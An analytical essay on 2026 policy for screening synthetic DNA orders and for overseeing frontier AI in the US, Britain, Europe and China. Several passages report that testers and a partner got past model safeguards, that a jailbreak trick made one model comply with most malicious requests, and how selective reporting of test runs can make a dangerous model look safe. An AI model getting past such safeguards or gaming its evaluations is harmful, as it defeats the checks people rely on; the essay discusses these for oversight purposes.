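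Sources disagreed about which rules applied, so a company that wanted to obey the law would have struggled to find out what it required. Epstein and colleagues describe the 2024 framework as rescinded and report that researchers were unsure whether the 2023 guidance still counted. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis, instead treats the framework as continuing until officials replaced it. The health department's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that agencies would revise or replace it. On 2 October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) warned suppliers that the stricter stage would begin in 11 days and that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised.

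Pressure had been growing since June, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists Nobel laureates, security experts from both parties and DNA manufacturers as other signatories. Three weeks later Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, cited the letter when he wrote to the head of the science office about the risks.

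### What the 2026 policy requires

The White House issued its replacement, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, describes the main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

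The biggest change from 2024 is that suppliers' own assurances are no longer enough. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test the screening software and the suppliers. The software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

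Penalties fall on the buyers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payment under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to check what their laboratories buy. Nervous administrators may go too far and demand paperwork for orders that nobody considers dangerous, as in Pahlka's cascade of rigidity.

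The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and reach full force in October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. His comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on an article in *Science*. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Under Biden's order, NIST did not produce comparable specifications in nearly 15 months. It starts from a better position this time. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports encouraging results from NIST's recent work on measuring how well screening tools perform.

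The rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. 王 reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older machines but does not require it.

### Why it was late

The White House has not published a reason for the delay, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Lack of legal authority is unlikely to be the reason, because the 2024 framework had already attached screening conditions to research grants, and the replacement does the same.

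In 2010 a National Academies study found that scientists could not predict from a sequence alone whether it would make an organism dangerous, and specialists still disagreed in 2024 about which sequences to flag. This technical difficulty helps explain why the early guidance kept to lists of regulated pathogens. It explains the missed deadline of August 2025 less well, because the policy leaves most of the hard technical work for NIST to do afterwards, and the White House could have given NIST the same instructions a year earlier.

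Staff cuts may have contributed. Mehta and Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, say that staff and budget cuts stalled important biosecurity work at the health department. But the science office was in charge of this policy, and no source shows that the office lacked the people to write it.

Politics probably mattered most, though the parties were not fighting about DNA screening. Biden's screening framework was based on a broad order about AI, which Trump revoked along with many of Biden's other policies. His administration then promised something stronger, and its AI plan of July 2025 listed screening as a priority. According to ChinaTalk, the administration then paid little attention to biosecurity until the AI incidents of 2026 made the risks seem less theoretical. If that is right, screening was delayed for more than a year because nobody powerful considered it urgent,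 even though hardly anyone opposed it.

Some experts would not have hurried either. Epstein and colleagues describe a school of thought that considers screening requirements largely performative, since universities already oversee the laboratories where most of this DNA ends up. Others think AI could let a malicious person engineer a pandemic, which would make a 15-month delay reckless. Screening costs so little compared with a pandemic that the second group's policy is worthwhile even if the group is not very likely to be right.

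### Why it stops at federal money

A president can attach conditions to federal grants, but generally needs Congress to impose new duties on companies and laboratories that take no federal money. A July 2026 policy on dangerous research, issued under the same executive order, states that "additional statutory action is required" to stop such work by all US entities (Jones Day, 2026). The guidelines that followed the Asilomar conference were similarly weak, because they did not bind companies and laboratories without federal funding.

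*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that roughly three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal money. The United States accounts for about 30–40% of the world's purchases, according to Mehta and Hopkins. If federally funded customers buy in proportion to their numbers, the policy directly covers about 23–30% of purchases worldwide. The real effect could be larger, because a supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. But it doesn't have to, and a supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

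Two bills would close this gap. According to Mondaq's summary, S. 3741 would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers, whoever is paying. It would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and order a review of how federal agencies divide up responsibility for biosecurity. The Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on 29 January 2026, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar co-sponsors it. The House bill, H.R. 10197, also has support from both parties and has been with the Energy and Commerce Committee since its introduction on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

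Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to agree on a single bill for the next Congress to pass early, with binding rules due within a year. Even if Congress passed it by the spring of 2027, the rules might not arrive until the spring of 2028. A statute would at least be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a later president could revise or withdraw as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's order.

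### Why suppliers ask for regulation

Gammack, who runs the synthetic DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that "companies do not usually ask the government to regulate them." Responsible suppliers pay for screening, delay some orders and refuse others, while a competitor that skips screening may win the business. Their position is close to what Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance, since they are willing to screen but want the government to make their competitors do it too.

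They also have selfish reasons. A disaster involving one company's DNA would hurt the whole industry, and established companies can afford compliance more easily than new ones. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could entrench large suppliers, and recommend public standards and a competitive market in screening services so that small firms don't have to build their own systems.

Gammack wants a single federal law instead of separate state ones, but in its absence state legislators have tried to regulate synthetic DNA themselves. California passed a law in 2022 on how its state universities buy it, and a 2026 bill there would regulate suppliers. A stricter Maryland bill failed in 2021 after a technology trade group argued that the matter needed federal regulation. No such regulation existed at the time, and there is still none for private buyers.

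Most suppliers would lose little by complying, so they are more like DuPont once it had substitutes to sell than like Meta. Slow progress in Washington is therefore a bad sign for governing technologies whose makers have more to lose.

### Britain, Europe and the suppliers elsewhere

| Place | Who has to screen | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Policy issued November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
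| United Kingdom | Nobody, though guidance asks all suppliers to | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
| European Union | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA there, if the law passes | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Private suppliers, if the law passes | Stalled by a dispute over other parts of the bill |
| China | Nobody under a national screening policy | Some large suppliers screen voluntarily |

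Britain's guidance is similar in scope to the American guidance of 2023. Britain asks suppliers to check the identity of every customer and to have customers update their details every 18 months, but there is no penalty for suppliers that don't comply.

The European proposal is more ambitious than anything the US government has adopted, because it would bind private companies regardless of who their customers are. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. However, the Irish data protection fines suggest that national enforcement can be slow even when the maximum penalty is large.

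No country can regulate the whole market alone. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count. BGI, one of the largest, has joined the industry consortium and says it follows the consortium's standards. Foreign companies that want to sell to American researchers will also have to meet the new US rules, so Mehta and Hopkins think market access could spread screening faster than diplomacy. Market access gives the US less leverage over suppliers that sell mainly in their own country.

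The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, without making DNA expensive or slow to obtain for legitimate buyers (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). So even the policy's keenest supporters do not expect complete coverage by then.

### What the treaties add

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, deals mostly with preventing and responding to outbreaks and contains little on who may buy DNA. Governments left the hardest question, how countries should share samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines, to an annex that negotiators were due to present in May 2026. The agreement could not open for signature without that annex, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect. It also gives the WHO no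 power to dictate national policy, and the United States left the organisation in January 2026.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no verification system, which helped the Soviet Union run a secret weapons programme. Governments spent years negotiating a verification system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose companies' secrets.

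Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can look for highly enriched uranium, which has few civilian uses, whereas a laboratory that makes vaccines may have much the same equipment as one that makes weapons. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but the convention still has no inspectors. It requires each member to prevent anyone on its territory from making biological weapons and lets national governments decide how.

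## Governing frontier AI: what governments have managed so far

A few companies develop most frontier AI, so governments have far fewer suppliers to watch than they do in the market for synthetic DNA. The United States, where many of the leading companies are based, used this advantage twice in 2026, both times against Anthropic. It has been much less successful at learning what the models can do and at using what its own testers know.

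### Two orders against one company

In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

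The Pentagon questions Anthropic's reliability because it fears the company could design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considers necessary and allowed by contract. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument by two votes to one. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

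In a ruling a month earlier, a federal judge in California had called a parallel designation, made under a different law, "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, so the government may have had a lawful basis for one designation and an improper motive for the other. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. The administration opposes a rehearing (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

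The second order came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used its export control powers to tell Anthropic to suspend all use of its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic then disabled both models for its customers. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government acted because a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, had found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the version meant for the public. The method gave users abilities comparable to those of Mythos, which is exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

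Both sides could be right, because a weakness matters more in a model that can do more damage. To settle the question, someone had to try the method on several models and compare what each could then do.

The government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos from 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on standards for future releases. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

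The June order was close to what Mann calls despotic power, because officials acted first and negotiated afterwards, although they relied on an existing law. It worked because Anthropic was within the government's reach, as an American company that runs its models on computers it can control and can therefore switch them off. A similar order could not have shut down a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. In July, when the administration was again debating whether to restrict Chinese models, Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* pointed out that a company with its own copy of one could keep running it indefinitely.

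The order also shows why speed does little for legitimacy in Levi's sense. The government had no consistent rules from which another company could learn which weaknesses justify a ban, or a customer could learn why it did not count as trusted. In the Pentagon case, judges have at least published their reasons, including reasons for thinking the government was wrong.

### A testing centre with little influence

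Infrastructural power over AI begins with people who can tell what a model can do, and the US government has some of them at CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders. Neither officials nor companies are legally required to listen to CAISI.

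CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Straight Arrow News counts him as the third head to leave in about a year. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

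Congress has given CAISI $10 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government loan spread over two years raises the total for 2026 to about $15 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that the centre would benefit from more money, since the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies. A bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre should get closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew exactly what it would need. Transformer reports that a House budget rule also kept the bill from going above $20 million.

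By November the centre had been renamed CAISSI but still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that critics worry the White House could alter or mute findings the industry dislikes, while others think the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money.

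The supporters have a point, because in June the centre had relevant knowledge but little contact with the people making the decision. The critics' worry is harder to dismiss while the assessments stay secret, because outsiders cannot compare the testers' findings with what officials did.

Not every change of staff has reduced expertise. In November the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had carried out a June executive order meant to give the government more information about AI models before their release. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* quotes a person familiar with the change as saying that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials. His successor, Kirsten Davies, had been a senior cybersecurity executive at several companies.

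### Britain's testers

Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's. The two figures are consistent if Transformer included the loan and ABC News did not, since both then imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million a year.

The British institute's results are easier to see. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is good evidence that the British testers are useful. It is weaker evidence that the American testers are not, because CAISI may have reported problems that the companies did not publish.

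In December 2025 UK AISI reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the work was getting harder. For some requests about biological weapons, its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later. A government can learn from such tests how much protection a company's safeguards provide and whether that protection is improving.

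UK AISI has no regulatory powers, however. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but companies still give the institute access voluntarily. They could refuse, or release a model over its objections. The institute's influence comes partly from its staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. British testers are thus at least as close to political power as the Americans, but they still publish their work.

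### Europe's law

The European Union has the powers that Britain lacks. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

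The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers took effect only in August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies may follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The code was due by May 2025 and appeared in July, about three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but the law still applies to its models.

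The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. That is large for an AI regulator, but the office also promotes European AI and coordinates national authorities, so only some of its staff check frontier models.

The best-known delay affects a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants. These were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. Many member states had also missed their deadline for naming the national authorities that would enforce the law. These are mostly failures of capacity, but political will matters too, because a government worried about falling behind has a reason to welcome delays. Satariano and Kang, in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left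 behind*, describe a meeting near Brussels in September 2026 where the EU's new AI envoy talked about using AI for economic gain, while others raised safety.

### China's filings and labels

China has regulated chatbots since August 2023. Before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under the technical standard, companies should check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. Content that violates "core socialist values" is first on the standard's list of risks.

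Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Some labels must be visible or audible, and files must carry a hidden label in their data. Social media platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about material that seems to be AI-generated. A user can ask for a copy without a visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

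By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration. It also reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 pieces of content in the first stage of a campaign that spring. These figures show that the Chinese state can reach many companies, but they can't be used to calculate the rate of compliance because they exclude violations that officials didn't detect.

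China's rules also focus mainly on what the public sees. In September 2025, when CAISI still published its assessments, it found that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. As an American agency, CAISI has some interest in making Chinese models look bad, but the gap is very large. China's filing rules also exempt systems that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, and the most capable models may be used only internally for their first months.

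### What American law requires

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days but within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. According to *United States*, Tam's overview for businesses, Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has chosen narrower rules on internal reporting and whistleblowers.

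The fines are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The laws probably depend more on publicity and on companies' wish to avoid being sued by the state than on fines.

California has struggled to carry out a simpler law on AI. In 2023 it told its technology department to list every high-risk automated system that state agencies used to assist or replace officials' judgement. The department emailed agencies in two rounds and reported that there were none. Siegel Singh (2026), in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, found several likely candidates that agencies had disclosed publicly. Some of her examples, such as software that helps tax staff write replies, may not be high-risk. But the state's unemployment office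 uses an algorithm to score applications for likely fraud, which does seem to count. A state that struggles to identify high-risk AI in its own agencies may also struggle to judge a developer's incident report.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. By 17 September 2026, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that members had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

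| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards before release or internal use |
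| Notable feature | The least prescriptive of the three | Close to the administration's present approach, but in law | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models do unintended things that harm others, and it would let CAISI require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which could in effect ban fully automated research. The Commerce secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

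The November elections improved the odds of a federal AI law. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and will have 56 of 100 senators (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But Trump has rejected calls for regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far.

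Congress can also cause its own delays. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*, a Swedish digest of New York Times reporting, reports that both parties are more willing to regulate AI than before, but Senator Chris Van Hollen compares the Senate's pace to a glacier's.

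For now the federal government relies mainly on the voluntary accord that companies signed in September. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the month, and to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These deadlines make the accord more concrete, but the companies will still choose the people who check them, and four weeks is a short time to find an auditor who understands frontier models.

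### What an inspector would have to see

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carried out the most detailed outside check of a frontier company so far. From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview employees so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's version of a standard index of test scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration.

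Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check but thought a "roadmap" for competitors would increase the risks that worried METR. In his full statement, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also called the information commercially sensitive, so the company had a selfish reason as well as a public-spirited one. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered without seeing the evidence.

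METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. This is useful because readers at least know where they are relying on METR's word.

An earlier report shows the difference access can make. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the best estimate just below two and said the true figure was more likely to be lower, though a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public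 sentence was not false, but it left out most of the doubt, and a regulator who had seen nothing else would have had no reason to ask further questions.

A regulator would face the same problem if a law took effect when AI doubled the pace of research. If the estimated speedup were 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, the true figure could be above or below the threshold of 2. The law would have to specify who makes the estimate and what happens when the result is unclear, or the company would decide both.

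An inspector would also need to see models before release, because the models behind the recent acceleration were internal and unavailable to the public. A rule that applies only at release, like China's filing rule, would not cover them, but the SAFE AI Act would cover internal use.

Summaries of test results are not enough for inspectors, because a company can choose which results to include. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of looking safe each time it takes a test. If the company runs the test five times and submits only the best result, the model has an 83% chance of appearing safe (1 − 0.7⁵). An inspector with the complete log would see the failures. This can happen without dishonesty, since staff may sincerely believe that a technical fault caused the failed runs.

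Interviews with employees help explain the records but cannot replace them. Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, but the figure comes partly from informal polls. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because people are bad at estimating effects on productivity. If Anthropic's staff were 12 times as productive in everything that mattered, it would be odd for the models to be improving only about twice as fast.

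Someone then has to interpret the evidence, which can be hard even for specialists. METR says that much of the material it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

Secrecy need not prevent oversight. A tax inspector sees a company's accounts without publishing them, and an AI inspector could likewise see everything that Anthropic cut from METR's assessment. The public would then have to trust the inspector, so a regulator should at least publish its conclusions and state which ones depend on secret evidence, as METR did. An agency that published nothing would need much more trust than most Americans have in their government.

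In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access that its own risk assessors have. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited cuts to protect information such as customer data and some details of how models are built (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free use of their models (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). The arrangement resembles what the SAFE AI Act would require of every leading developer, but it is voluntary, so a company can withdraw, and the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to take part.

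### Unable or unwilling?

The easiest way to tell whether a government lacks capacity or will is to ask what would happen if its leaders decided tomorrow to fix a problem. In three cases, the US government has the means to act but has chosen not to use them. CAISI could start publishing assessments again within days, because it has already written some. The White House could require officials to consult CAISI before they ban a model. Congress could vote on bills that its own committees have approved.

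CAISI's budget also depends mostly on political will. A regulator could place six people in each of five leading companies for $12 million a year, at $400,000 per person including equipment. That is more than CAISI's regular budget but trivial for the US government. Britain, with a much smaller economy, already spends several times as much on a similar institute.

Hiring is a more real limit, because a government can't get experienced testers immediately by approving more money. Europe's late standards and California's empty inventory also look like failures of capacity, although California might have done better with more effort than two rounds of emails. Britain, by contrast, has capable testers, but Parliament has given them no right of entry.

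China has plenty of both in the areas its leaders care about most. The state makes Chinese companies test their chatbots for forbidden political content, so weak protection against criminal misuse probably reflects its priorities more than inability. Even if it tried, though, China would find misuse hard to prevent because its companies release open models.

A lack of will can also turn into a lack of capacity. Specialists have less reason to join a centre that loses its directors, cannot publish and has little influence on decisions, and they may have gone elsewhere by the time a later government wants their advice. Time lost in Congress has a similar effect. If the SAFE AI Act became law in mid-2027, most of it would start around the end of 2028. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as nearly three years at the earlier rate, and the new inspectors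 would start with models that nobody had in mind when Congress wrote the law.
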